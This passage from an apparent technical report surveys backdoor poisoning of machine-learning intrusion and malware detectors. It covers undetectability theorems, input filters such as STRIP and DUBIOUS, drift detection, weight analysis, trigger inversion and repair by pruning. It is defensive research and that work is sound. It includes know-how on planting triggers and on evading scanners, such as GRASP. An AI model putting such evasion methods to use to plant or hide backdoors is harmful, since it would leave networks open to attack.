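Kaneko treats this as a separate question from the lemma, and names red teaming (authorised attacks that test a system) and analysis after an incident as likely sources of triggered examples. Defenders could also search the suspect model for inputs that set off the backdoor. In one experiment, an existing search method called Piccolo generated candidate inputs, and the model's responses to them served as the labels. Each trigger was a combination of one to ten text strings that all had to be present.

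With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender generally needed about three times as many samples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 samples. But Piccolo searched for inputs that produced a known phrase. A defender searching an intrusion detector would look for inputs labeled "benign" for no apparent reason, and ordinary mistakes could mislead the search.

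Reconstruction is also a different task from detection. The lemma helps a defender who already has triggered examples to recognise more of them, but it offers no way to decide whether an unknown model has a backdoor.

### The route of poisoning decides what detection can hope for

The theorems are consistent because they concern different kinds of access. An attacker limited to labels has to teach the model a rule that others could learn, but one who controls the training code's randomness or writes the weights can put information into the model without teaching it by example.

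| Route | What the theorems establish | What the defender can hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified labels | Kaneko: others can learn any rule the attacker installs | Reconstruction, given enough labelled trigger observations |
| Correctly labelled poison | None of these results applies | Methods that work in experiments, without a guarantee |
| Random numbers used in training | Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues; Bogdanov and colleagues: undetectable or nearly so in certain networks | Protecting the randomness, or recognising triggered traffic later |
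| Direct changes to the model | Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues: undetectable through queries | Inspection of the architecture and weights, which may also fail |

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues doubt that a backdoor planted by data poisoning could be white-box undetectable, because existing defences can often find the traces poisoning leaves in a network's internal activity. An owner who trained a detector in-house, with trusted code and a trusted source of random numbers, therefore has reason to keep looking for a backdoor. But a buyer who received only the finished model from an untrusted supplier can't treat a clean test result as proof that it has no backdoor.

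### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to defend against a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest method applies when the correct score is a linear function of the features. To classify a suspicious input x*, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x* and uses the model's scores for them to extrapolate the score at x*. If an input at distance 4 scores 10 and one at distance 2 scores 6, the score at x* should be about 2. The defender repeats this with other random inputs and takes the median. The method never uses the model's score for x*, which the attacker may control. Each input it uses looks like a random draw from ordinary data,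 where the model is usually right.

Randomised smoothing, an older technique that averages the model's outputs on slightly altered copies of x*, lacks this protection. An attacker who expects it can corrupt the model's outputs on all inputs near x*. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that smoothing works if the trigger changes the input by less than the smoothing covers, but this requires the attacker to keep the change within a limit that the defender knows.

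The proofs in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* require the suspect model to be accurate on ordinary data, which the defender can check with a modest number of correctly labelled samples. They also require the true relation between inputs and labels to be simple enough, which the defender usually has to assume. The paper covers relations close to a linear function or a polynomial, where the method cleans one verdict at a time, and a class of functions on yes-or-no features that includes shallow decision trees, where the defender can produce a whole clean model. In each case the defender has to know how the inputs are distributed, and the main theorems assume that they are spread evenly over their range.

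Network traffic doesn't fit these conditions well. Packet counts, durations and byte totals depend on one another, so most evenly spread combinations don't match any real flow, and the detector's accuracy on real traffic doesn't carry over to them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also assume that nature determines the data and its correct labels, but attackers produce much of the malicious traffic a detector sees.

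The accuracy requirement is strict too. The basic linear method guarantees a score within δ of the right one only if the suspect model is within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of features. With 121 features and δ = 0.1, the model would have to be accurate to about 0.00004. A refined version tolerates larger errors if the noise in the true labels is harmless. The results are described in the paper as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice, and it has yet to be developed for intrusion detectors. The practical repair methods covered later have no such proofs but require less of the data.

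### Do the lattice assumptions still stand?

Several of the undetectability proofs assume that lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find points that lie unusually close together. Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of recovering a hidden list of numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. The cryptographer Oded Regev proved that an efficient method for LWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for the hardest cases of certain lattice problems, a result restated in *Beyond LWE* (2026).

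The proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions to different degrees. The proof that one of the 2022 white-box backdoors is undetectable relies on the lattice assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem needs such an assumption only for the claim that outsiders can't find equally good patterns, not for the closeness of the two models. The black-box result assumes only that one-way functions exist.

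Two advances in late 2026 bear on the assumption that LWE is hard. In October, *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (2026) gave faster methods for a form of LWE with small errors. Their running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so they don't contradict the assumption behind Bogdanov and colleagues' main theorem, which is only that no polynomial-time method exists. The theorem's variant for a first layer with a single output makes a stronger assumption, which a smaller speedup could contradict.

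On November 30, Anthropic released a method, found by an internal Claude model, for solving Module-LWE on a quantum computer faster than researchers had thought possible. Two of NIST's new encryption standards rely on Module-LWE, a structured form of LWE. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* describes the result as a theoretical route to breaking those standards. Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography* (2026) reports that CIRG, a group of cryptographers, calls the method "galactic", meaning that it would need an impractically large amount of computation at today's sizes.

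An impractical method can still matter to these proofs because they concern how running time grows. But the 2022 proof relies on problems over arbitrary lattices, and a method that exploits the structure of Module-LWE may not work on those. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) also announced weaknesses in other cryptography that protects the internet, and said these are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

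The lattice assumptions therefore still hold against ordinary computers and, with a smaller margin, against quantum ones. Breaking them completely would do little to help the owner of an intrusion detector, because it would undermine one proof about a kind of network that few detectors resemble. The black-box result and the statistical closeness would still hold.

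## How can triggered traffic be caught when the model is already poisoned?

A defender who can't tell whether a detector has a backdoor can keep it running and check each session individually. An input filter makes altered copies of a session, runs them through the suspect model and compares the outputs. If the outputs change unusually, the filter rejects the session or passes it to an analyst. The model's verdicts don't have to be correct, because the filter only measures how the outputs change when the session is altered.

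Most of a triggered attack session looks malicious, and only the trigger keeps the verdict at "benign". If an alteration damages the trigger, the malicious content should decide the verdict and the malware logit should rise sharply. An ordinary benign session's verdict doesn't depend on a single part like this, so the same amount of damage should change its score less.

### From STRIP to DUBIOUS

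An influential early filter, *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), relied on nearly the opposite effect in image classifiers with a trigger that forces any picture into one class. It blended each incoming picture with 100 clean ones in turn. A clean picture of the digit 8 received many different labels, but with the trigger on it, the label was always 7, the attacker's choice, because the trigger survived the blending and still determined the label.

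They measured the variety of the answers by their entropy:

H = −(1/N) × Σ p · log₂ p, summed over all N blends and all classes,

where p is the probability the model gives a class for one blend. H is zero if the model is certain of its answer every time, so a low value points to a trigger.

Gao and colleagues set the threshold using only clean pictures. They assumed that the entropy of these pictures follows a normal distribution and chose the threshold so that 1% of them would fall below it. In one test on small photographs, the mean entropy was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, which gives a threshold of 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27. They used 0.28, and no triggered picture got through. In their five tests at the 1% setting, the filter missed between 0% and 1.85% of triggered pictures. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended the approach beyond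 images.

STRIP is poorly suited to a detector with only two classes. If STRIP blends a clean benign session with other benign sessions, the verdict should stay benign, and the resulting low entropy would look like a sign of a trigger.

Some later image filters expect triggered inputs to be less stable. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes one that applies common corruptions to an image and checks for inconsistent changes in its label. The two expectations are compatible because a triggered input looks unusually steady under noise that leaves the trigger intact and unusually unstable under noise that breaks it.

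*DUBIOUS* (Yudin and Izmailov, 2023) avoids choosing between the two. Its filter disturbs an input at several strengths and records statistics on the model's answers, including the average logit, as the input's signature. An outlier test then compares each new signature with the stored signatures of known clean samples. The filter can catch a triggered input if the model reacts to it unusually, in whichever direction. But the model may also react unusually to traffic from a newly installed application, and the 2024 filter was an attempt to distinguish such traffic from triggered inputs.

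### The 2024 algorithm step by step

Yudin and colleagues replaced the signature with one number, the percentage change in the malware logit. On network traffic, their procedure works as follows:

1. Run the session through the model and record its malware logit, m₀.
2. Rank the session's features by importance. The ranking comes from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's output.
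3. Choose a magnitude k and replace the k most important features with the values they have in a randomly chosen malware sample.
4. Record the malware logit of the altered copy. Repeat step 3 with other malware samples, and average the results to get m_k. The network experiment used 100 copies.
5. Calculate the absolute percentage change:

   C(k) = |m_k − m₀| / |m₀| × 100%.

6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at other magnitudes. The network experiment went from 0 to 200 features.

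The defender then rejects sessions whose change at a chosen magnitude exceeds a threshold. The altered copies go only to the model, so they don't have to be valid network traffic.

If the magnitude k is too small, the trigger survives and the triggered session doesn't stand out. If k is too large, the copies consist mostly of malware content and every session's score changes. Yudin and colleagues expected a range in between where scores change most for triggered sessions, less for sessions from unfamiliar sources, and least for familiar sessions.

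The invented logits below show this pattern.

| Session | Undisturbed malware logit | Average after disturbance | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with the trigger | −4 | +5 | 9 / 4 = 225% |
| New legitimate application | −4 | +2 | 6 / 4 = 150% |
| Familiar legitimate application | −4 | −2 | 2 / 4 = 50% |

A threshold of 180% would reject only the attack. All three sessions moved towards "malicious", which is what malware content should cause, so the filter depends on how far each one moved.

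The check takes a lot of computation. At one magnitude with 100 copies, the model has to run 101 times per session instead of once. Gao and colleagues found that ten copies were enough in one of their image tests, where the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for ordinary classification. Ten may also be enough for traffic, but a busy network has to check far more sessions than a camera does images.

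### Where the percentage misleads

Dividing by the undisturbed logit exaggerates small shifts when that logit is close to zero. If the logit moves from −0.2 to +0.3, a shift of 0.5, the change is 250%. If it moves from −10 to +4, the change is 140%, although the shift is 28 times as large. A threshold of 150% would reject the first session and accept the second. When the undisturbed logit is exactly zero, the percentage is undefined.

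Adding the same number to both logits also changes the percentage, but it does not change the model's verdicts because, as explained earlier, the probability of "malicious" depends only on the difference between the logits. Adding 3 to both turns the move from −4 to +5 into a move from −1 to +8, or 900%. Subtracting 5 instead turns it into a move from −9 to 0, or 100%. Two detectors that always give identical probabilities could therefore need very different thresholds.

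A defender could instead measure how much the difference between the logits shifts, without dividing by anything. This removes both problems, but Yudin and colleagues didn't test it.

Averaging can also hide large changes in the logit. If half the altered copies of a session have a logit of +1 and the other half −9, the average is still −4, so the measured change is 0%, even though the verdict may have flipped on half the copies. A filter that also recorded how much the logits vary across copies would detect this.

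Finally, the absolute value discards the direction of the change. A move from −4 to −13 also counts as 225%, even though the disturbance made the session look more harmless, which breaking a trigger should not do.

### The test on network traffic

The network experiment used USTC-TFC2016, a public dataset with traffic from four legitimate applications (Gmail, Facetime, Skype and FTP) and four botnets (HTBot, Shifu, Tinba and Geodo). Yudin and colleagues turned each session into a 28-by-28 image, as described earlier, and trained ResNet-18 networks, a standard design for classifying images. For each model, 5% of the benign training samples carried the trigger, which was confined to the payload and could occupy up to 100 of the image's 784 bytes.

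To simulate concept drift, they left one application or botnet out of the training data and used it only in testing. They combined three trigger types with four choices of held-out traffic to make 12 poisoned models, then kept the eight on which the attack succeeded more than 75% of the time.

| Trigger type | Gmail held out | Skype held out | Shifu held out | Tinba held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
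| MinPopulation (values rare in the data) | 77.4% | 80.0% | 80.1% | 79.1% |
| CountAbsSHAP (values common in the data) | 77.6% | 86.1% | not kept | 84.9% |
| CombinedGreedy (chosen to work in real samples) | 79.7% | not kept | not kept | not kept |

The percentages are attack success rates. Only one model with the third type of trigger passed the cutoff, so the experiment provides the least evidence about this type, which was designed to be the most practical.

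The clearest result came from a model with a MinPopulation trigger and Gmail held out. With 100 features replaced, the malware logit changed on average by about

- 225% for triggered samples,
- 150% for Gmail, which was new to the model, and
- 25% to 75% for the familiar kinds of traffic.

The differences remained statistically significant at higher magnitudes. However, they are differences between averages over 50 samples, so many individual sessions can still overlap, and a filter has to classify each session individually.

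Separation appeared at about the expected magnitude. The trigger could fill up to 100 bytes, and bytes that control the verdict should rank high in importance, so replacing the 100 most important bytes probably overwrites much of the trigger. The attack also used SHAP to choose where to put its trigger, which may have made the trigger easier for the filter to find than one from a different attack.

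When Tinba was held out of training, triggered samples again stood out once more than 100 features had been replaced, but the unfamiliar Tinba samples changed about as much as familiar traffic. Yudin and colleagues suggest that this is because Gmail sessions form their own cluster, while Tinba sessions are scattered among the other classes, so a model trained without Tinba would still have been trained on similar traffic.

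The replacement values may also play a part. They come from malware, so they should not change the score of a Tinba session much, since Tinba is malware too. Gmail is harmless, so they push it towards "malicious". The models with Skype and Shifu held out can be used to test this. If the replacement values are the main cause, Skype should behave like Gmail and Shifu like Tinba.

The drift in this experiment was mild, since the models still classified most of the held-out traffic correctly. Drift that causes many errors is the main reason operators retrain, and it might change the logits more.

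### Choosing a threshold

Yudin and colleagues judged each threshold by

score = detection rate − highest false positive rate of any clean class.

Using the highest false positive rate instead of the average is sensible because an average can hide a single application that the filter makes unusable. Suppose a filter catches 90% of triggered sessions but wrongly rejects 2%, 4% and 6% of sessions from three familiar applications and 50% from a fourth. Subtracting the average false positive rate of 15.5% from the detection rate gives a score of 74.5 points, which looks respectable. Subtracting the highest rate gives only 40 points.

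The best thresholds were between about 140% and 160%, and the average change for unseen Gmail sessions was about 150%. If Gmail's values are spread evenly around that average, a threshold of 150% would reject about half of Gmail sessions. The real share may be lower, since a few sessions with logits near zero could have pulled the average up. Even so, a filter tuned this way would probably reject a good deal of harmless traffic in the weeks after a company adopts a new mail service.

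Raising the threshold to 200% would cause fewer false alarms on Gmail sessions but let more attacks through, because triggered samples average only 225%. The Tinba model doesn't have this problem, because both familiar and unfamiliar traffic stay well below the triggered samples. A defender can't know in advance which kind of drift the next application will cause.

### The test on Android apps

The second experiment tested whether the method works on a different kind of input. Yudin and colleagues took 152,188 Android apps from 2015 and 2016 and described each by 10,000 features. They trained four neural networks, each with three hidden layers, on data in which 2% of the samples were poisoned. The models were at least 98.4% accurate, and the attack succeeded between 59% and 73% of the time, so none would have met the 75% attack success threshold used in the network experiment.

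The drifting samples were malware from families left out of the training data because they had very few members. This drift was much harsher than in the network test, and the models were not significantly better than random guessing on these samples.

Triggered apps again showed the largest upward trend as the magnitude rose to 400 features, followed by drifting apps. This order matches the network result with Gmail, which is encouraging given how different the inputs are. But Yudin and colleagues report only a trend for Android, without a detection rate or a best threshold. They also used 10,000 altered copies at each magnitude, which may be acceptable for an app store that checks each app once but is far too many for live traffic.

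The explanation is less clear here because Yudin and colleagues took the replacement values from benign apps, since all the drifting samples were malware. When the filter overwrites a trigger with benign values, removing the trigger should move the verdict towards "malicious", but the new values should move it back towards "benign". The absolute value doesn't show which effect was stronger. In practice, a defender would also have to choose the replacement values before knowing whether the next unfamiliar samples will be benign or malicious.

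### How DUBIOUS did on the same traffic

As mentioned earlier, DUBIOUS caught 96% of the poisoned samples in the botnet traffic but had an error rate of 32%. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples, DUBIOUS must have rejected about 60% of the clean ones:

(4% + 60%) / 2 = 32%.

On held-out Gmail traffic, the error rate rose to 72%, compared with 50% for random guessing on an even mix. DUBIOUS was about equally wrong on clean and poisoned samples, so it would have caught only about 28% of the poisoned ones. An unfamiliar application can therefore cause missed attacks as well as false alarms, because the stored signatures no longer describe normal traffic.

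The 2024 filter probably handles drift better, but Yudin and colleagues didn't measure both methods the same way. They report an error rate for DUBIOUS, but for their own filter they report the difference between its detection rate and its highest false positive rate.

### Why drift detectors can't replace the filter

A drift detector looks for samples that differ from the training data. One of the best known is the subject of Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE*. It trains an auto-encoder that places samples of the same class close together and samples of different classes far apart. For each new sample, CADE measures the distance d to the centre of each class and calculates

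A = |d − typical distance| / spread,

where the typical distance is the median for that class's training samples and the spread is based on how far their distances lie from that median. If A is above 3.5 for every class, CADE reports drift. For a class with a typical distance of 2 and a spread of 0.5, a new sample at distance 5 has A = 6. The sample is drifting unless it fits another class better.

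CADE is good at this task, with an average F1 score of at least 0.96 on Android malware and network intrusion data. On a security company's collection of Windows malware, it scored 0.95 when trained on ten families and tested on 160 new ones.

But CADE was built to find unfamiliar samples, and both a new application and a triggered attack can be unfamiliar. When Yudin and colleagues applied it to their Android data, drifting and poisoned samples spread across the auto-encoder's whole map. Many small malware families formed no clear groups either. No distance threshold could have separated the poisoned samples from the drifting ones.

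A drift detector can still help by sending suspicious samples to human analysts. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a company whose analysts inspect the 500 samples that drift most. The attacker has to get triggered malware past both the classifier and the analysts.

In the Windows test, poisoning the classifier alone worked between 87% and 100% of the time with the strongest trigger allowed, and as little as 74% of the time with weaker ones. With CADE in place, even the strongest trigger sometimes became less successful as the attacker added more poison. CADE's auto-encoder has to keep the poisoned samples distinct from one another, but there is limited room near the centre of the benign class, so it moves samples with the trigger further away. In one case, increasing the number of poisoned samples from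 100 to 1,000 raised the average anomaly score of triggered malware relative to the benign class from 504 to 1,016. The effect didn't appear in the same dataset with a larger auto-encoder, which had enough room. Defenders shouldn't count on this protection, because it is a side effect of using a small auto-encoder.

The inspection takes a lot of work. In the Windows test, 500 files were 8% of the 6,212 that arrived that month. Inspecting the same share of a dataset the size of Ariffin's would mean reading about 55,000 flows.

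### Why new legitimate traffic causes the most confusion

A model has little basis for classifying traffic from an application that wasn't in its training data. It may label the traffic benign because a few features resemble those of traffic it was trained on. Replacing those features can then change the score a great deal, just as breaking a trigger does. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that even systems trained only on normal traffic depend on that traffic covering all possible cases, which it often doesn't.

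New applications also produce much more traffic than a careful attacker. Suppose a network carries 100,000 sessions a day, including 5,000 from a new application and ten that carry the trigger. Suppose also that a filter catches 90% of triggered sessions but wrongly rejects 2% of familiar sessions and 50% of those from the new application.

| Traffic | Sessions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered attacks | 10 | 9 |
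| New application | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Familiar traffic | 94,990 | 1,900 |

Only nine of the 4,409 rejected sessions, or 0.2%, are attacks. The new application accounts for 5% of the traffic but more than half of the false alarms. These numbers are invented, but any filter that reacts strongly to unfamiliar traffic will have this problem when attacks are rare.

False alarms also harm the next model. If the filter rejects half of the new application's sessions, the next model is trained only on the other half, which were already the most stable. The detector may then take longer to learn the application's traffic.

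Statistical guarantees don't solve this. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), which looks for poisoned pairs of images and text, uses conformal prediction, a method that converts suspicion scores into p-values. In its standard form, for a reference set of n clean samples,

p = (1 + number of reference samples with a score at least as high) / (n + 1).

With 299 reference samples, rejecting inputs with p ≤ 1% means rejecting those that at most two reference samples match or exceed. This keeps the false positive rate at or below 1% only if clean inputs are exchangeable with the reference samples, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. Sessions from an application installed after the defender collected the reference set violate this condition. STRIP's threshold has the same weakness and also assumes a normal distribution.

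A company usually knows when it installs new software, which is information the filter lacks. The company can run the application on a freshly built machine, add those sessions to the reference set and calculate a separate threshold for them. If that threshold is looser, an attacker could exploit it by disguising triggered traffic as the new application, so the company should tighten it again once the model has been retrained.

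Another way to tell drift from poisoning is to insert parts of the suspicious input into known samples and check how the model labels them. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) does this with a suspicious image and a few known clean ones. For an intrusion detector, parts of the suspicious session could be copied into known malware samples. A trigger should make many of them pass as benign. Bytes from a new mail service should do so less often, although they might also succeed if the model relies heavily on a few harmless-looking features. This test would distinguish drift from poisoning more directly than measuring instability, but the paper tested it only on images.

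### What has followed since 2024

Yudin and colleagues' experiment appears to be the only published test of an input filter against both triggered and drifting network traffic. The closest later work on intrusion detectors mainly examines datasets or models.

Høyheim and colleagues calculate how much each feature of a flow contributed to its verdict and group flows with similar contributions. Triggered flows should form their own group, because the same feature drives the verdict in all of them. They suggest that a defender could use this to block similar inputs. A flow from a new application may also have unusual contributions, but an analyst can see which feature is responsible, which a single percentage doesn't show. The method needs data that contains the trigger, though 1% of triggered samples was enough in their experiments.

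Spelter and colleagues search for triggers by comparing the suspect model with a second one trained on vetted data. The same comparison might improve an input filter. A session from a new application is probably unfamiliar if it is unstable in both models, but a trigger is more likely if it is unstable only in the suspect model. This would need a second model that is reasonably accurate and free of the backdoor, and nobody seems to have tested the approach on live sessions.

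Newer image filters need less from the defender. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) needs no clean samples or access to the model's internals. It divides a picture into regions, reconstructs the suspicious ones and checks whether the model's prediction changes. It then removes the trigger instead of rejecting the picture. A network version could overwrite suspicious bytes in the copy it gives the model and leave the real packets unchanged. A program can guess a covered part of a photograph from its surroundings, but encrypted payloads look random, so the surrounding bytes provide no such clues.

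There is also direct evidence that success on images may not carry over to other data. *TimeGuard* (2026) tested three input filters on models that forecast road traffic from a series of measurements. Random guessing would achieve an AUC of 0.5.

| Filter | AUC, random trigger | AUC, BackTime attack |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.518 | 0.501 |
| TeCo | 0.563 | 0.478 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.364 | 0.486 |

STRIP also took 278 seconds to process 200 samples, compared with 2.5 seconds without a filter. Unlike classification, forecasting produces a series of numbers with no classes to switch between, so these results don't rule out a good filter for intrusion detectors. Given these results, though, a defender should test any filter borrowed from image research on the company's own traffic, including applications the model has never seen, before letting it block anything.

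## How can a suspect model be inspected, repaired or retrained?

Besides filtering inputs, an owner who has the model file can inspect the model for signs of a backdoor, remove the part that reacts to the trigger, or train a replacement. Removal usually requires a good idea of what the trigger is, and training a replacement requires unpoisoned data.

### Weight analysis

TrojAI's participants developed many ways to inspect a finished model, and Reese and colleagues sort the main ones into two families, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the weights. A program calculates statistics for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread, and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. A second program, often a random forest, learns which statistics are associated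 with a backdoor from models already known to have or lack one.

A backdoor has to outweigh whatever else the model has learned about an input. In a small network, this requires changing individual weights enough to show up in the summary figures. In a large network, the backdoor can be spread over many weights, none of which changes enough to stand out.

Two networks can do exactly the same calculation with their hidden neurons in a different order, so comparing them weight by weight can match unrelated weights. One TrojAI team sorted the weights in each layer by size before comparing them. On digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On ResNet street-scene classifiers, it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, probably because they came from one ready-made model and their neurons were already in matching order. An inspector therefore needs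 to know how the suspect model was trained before deciding whether to sort its weights.

Another team added up the final layer's weights for each class and looked for a class with an unusually large total. This method doesn't suit a detector with two classes, because neither of two totals can be an outlier.

A company without comparison models could train its own and plant backdoors in half of them. In one TrojAI test on small image classifiers, 20 training models were enough for an AUC above 0.95. But a company with the clean data and code to do this could also train a new intrusion detector and discard the suspect one. Weight analysis is more useful to organizations that check many similar models, such as testing laboratories.

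### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that works as a trigger. For an intrusion detector, the search would go roughly as follows:

1. Take a set of malicious samples that the model classifies correctly.
2. Calculate gradients, which show how the model's output responds to a small change in each input value.
3. Use them to adjust a single pattern, applied to all the samples, until most of the verdicts change to "benign".
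4. Keep the pattern as small as possible, since planted triggers tend to be small.
5. Test the pattern on other samples and judge whether it works suspiciously well for its size.

The search produces a candidate trigger that an analyst can examine, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. However, the search takes much more computation and can fail if the trigger is large, varies between inputs or resembles ordinary data. TrojAI participants also developed GRASP, which refines backdoor attacks by altering how quickly the model's output changes near triggered inputs, so that gradient-based searches miss the trigger.

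False alarms were a problem throughout the programme, because small patterns can also change the verdicts of models without backdoors. A tool called Ex-Ray addresses this by comparing the internal features that a candidate trigger changes with those that normally separate the two classes. If they largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. It improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%, in tests only on image classifiers.

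This family is also hard to apply to two-class detectors. Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* that well-known tools such as Neural Cleanse look for a class that is abnormally easy to reach from the others, which requires more than two classes. The defender of an intrusion detector already knows which verdict the attacker wants, but has too few classes to make that comparison.

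### Scores on PDF, Android and botnet detectors

TrojAI's rounds on three kinds of malware detector all used clean-label poisoning, so their results are evidence about a kind of poisoning that the reconstruction lemma for falsified labels does not cover.

| | PDF malware | Android malware | Botnet traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 135 statistics per document | Yes-or-no features of an app | First 784 bytes of a session |
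| Type of model | Network of 2 to 7 layers | Simple feed-forward network | ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 |
| Average file size per model | 0.2 MB | 8 MB | 61 MB |
| Models supplied for training the inspection method | 120 | 120 | 48 |
| Best listed AUC, weight analysis | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Best listed AUC, trigger inversion | None listed | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Reese and colleagues list the weight-analysis score of 0.72 under "Malware Detection III", and the order of the rounds indicates that this was the botnet round. The test set had only 48 models, so chance alone could have moved either botnet score by 0.1 or more, and the difference between 0.72 and 0.71 is not meaningful.

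Weight analysis was also overconfident on the botnet models. Its cross-entropy, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 0.97, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every model.

The botnet models were far larger than the others and came with fewer examples to learn from. Either could explain the low score, and the round's results don't show which does. Trigger inversion did best in much of the programme, especially as models grew, but it had no advantage here. If a detector is a small network that reads flow statistics, its owner has some reason to try weight analysis. For a detector that reads raw bytes, neither family of methods has scored well enough to justify relying on a "clean" verdict.

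The PDF scores also varied widely between methods. One team scored 0.67 by analysing histograms of weights and singular values, 0.80 by training a network on the raw weights, and 0.91 by analysing how the weights would respond to inputs with candidate triggers. Another team scored 0.99 by measuring how much each input feature influenced the verdict.

While designing the Android round, the test team tried existing detection methods to make sure the task was difficult. The most successful, a gradient classifier, had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against models with a CombinedGreedy trigger, the type designed to work in real samples. The overall AUC is an average over the types of poisoned model, weighted by their numbers, so if a third of the poisoned models had this trigger, the method's AUC on the rest must have been about 0.995. An attacker who knew which trigger the method handled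 worst could use it and reduce detection to little better than chance.

### Plots and pruning in 2019

Before TrojAI's cyber rounds, Bachl and colleagues had already tried to find and remove backdoors in intrusion detectors. They found theirs with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output depends on one feature:

PDP(w) = average of f(x with the feature set to w), over all samples x.

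The trigger was a slight variation in TTL between the packets of a flow. Such variation is very rare in normal operation, occurring in only 965 of more than 2.3 million flows in one dataset and seven of more than two million in the other. An expert would therefore expect the feature to have little effect. The plot for the neural network instead showed the average output falling sharply towards "benign" at certain low values of the feature.

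A plot with widely spaced points could miss such a notch. Setting one feature to the same value in every flow can also create combinations that never occur in practice, for which the model's output means little. The team therefore also made accumulated local effects plots, which use only samples whose value is already close to w. Both kinds of plot show one feature at a time, so they might reveal little about a trigger that combines several individually harmless values.

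Removing the backdoor from the neural network was much harder. The standard method at the time was to prune neurons that were rarely active on clean data, since some of them might serve only the backdoor. Bachl and colleagues pruned the whole network, then only its first layer, then only its last, and the backdoor survived each time. They also tried changing how they measured activity, checking whether a training technique called dropout was responsible, and reversing the backdoor so that it made benign traffic look malicious, but none of this helped.

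The activity of many neurons only partly followed the presence of the trigger, which suggests that most neurons served both the backdoor and ordinary classification. Pruning such a neuron removes both functions. Fine-tuning on clean data did little better than pruning, and it took more computation than training a new model from scratch.

Random forests were easier to clean. Each tree puts a flow through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the verdict. Bachl and colleagues removed the leaves that clean validation samples reached least often. The best version removed only leaves with a "benign" verdict. Among leaves reached equally often, it started with those that took the fewest tests to reach, because a hand-made trigger is usually simple. On one dataset, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero, and accuracy was still well above 99% with 90% of the leaves removed.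 On the other, the trigger still worked about 30% of the time because some normal flows also had varying TTLs and reached the same leaves.

### Grouping flows by what drives the verdict

The method of Høyheim and colleagues also looks for a suspicious feature, but it examines individual verdicts instead of averages. It relies on a property of networks whose neurons use ReLU, a function that passes positive values on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any single input, the neurons at zero drop out and the rest of the network reduces to a weighted sum:

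score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + a constant.

The contribution of feature j is β_j × x_j. If a flow's duration has the value 4 and the coefficient 0.5, it adds 2 to the score. The coefficients differ between flows because different neurons are active. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the available data through the model and keep the flows it classifies as benign.
2. Calculate every feature's contribution for each flow, and group flows with similar contributions.
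3. Treat the largest group as normal, and find the features whose average contribution differs most from it in each of the other groups.
4. Have an analyst inspect those features, for example for one value that repeats in every flow.
5. Find the paths through the network that the suspicious group uses often and the normal group does not, and set the weights that lead into them from the suspect feature to zero.

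In the first experiment, the trigger was an unusual value of a flow's highest TTL. Høyheim and colleagues planted it in 1% of the samples and falsified the labels of the malicious ones. The clustering put 3,233 of the 3,236 grouped flows with this value in one cluster, which contained no other flows. The trigger in the second experiment used unusual values for both the highest and lowest TTL. The table shows the share of flows each model classified correctly before and after the repair.

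| Test flows | One feature, before | One feature, after | Two features, before | Two features, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, with trigger | 5.19% | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.48% |
| Malicious, without trigger | 91.34% | 90.91% | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Benign, with trigger | 99.98% | 98.90% | 99.99% | 99.96% |
| Benign, without trigger | 99.48% | 99.50% | 99.57% | 99.71% |

All of these percentages are consistent with a test of 10,000 flows, 231 of them malicious. If so, the first repair raised the number of triggered attacks the model caught from 12 to 210, compared with the 211 it caught when they had no trigger. It also raised false alarms on benign flows with the trigger from 2 to 107. This is a small drawback, since few benign flows would have that TTL value in practice.

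The repair needs no retraining and no clean dataset, but it does need data containing the trigger. It works only on networks whose neurons use ReLU or a similar function, and only if the backdoor uses distinct paths.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested one synthetic dataset, planted the backdoors themselves and did not compare their method with others. The two trigger features stood out less than the single one, so a trigger spread over many features may be harder to find. Both experiments were also fairly easy because the trigger values never occurred in ordinary traffic. A trigger made of common values might not form a group of its own.

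If analysts decide that a feature has no legitimate influence on the verdict, the owner could also give the model a constant, normal value for it. That would disable any trigger in that feature without changing the model's weights, but the model would lose any useful information the feature carried.

### Searching feature by feature against a baseline

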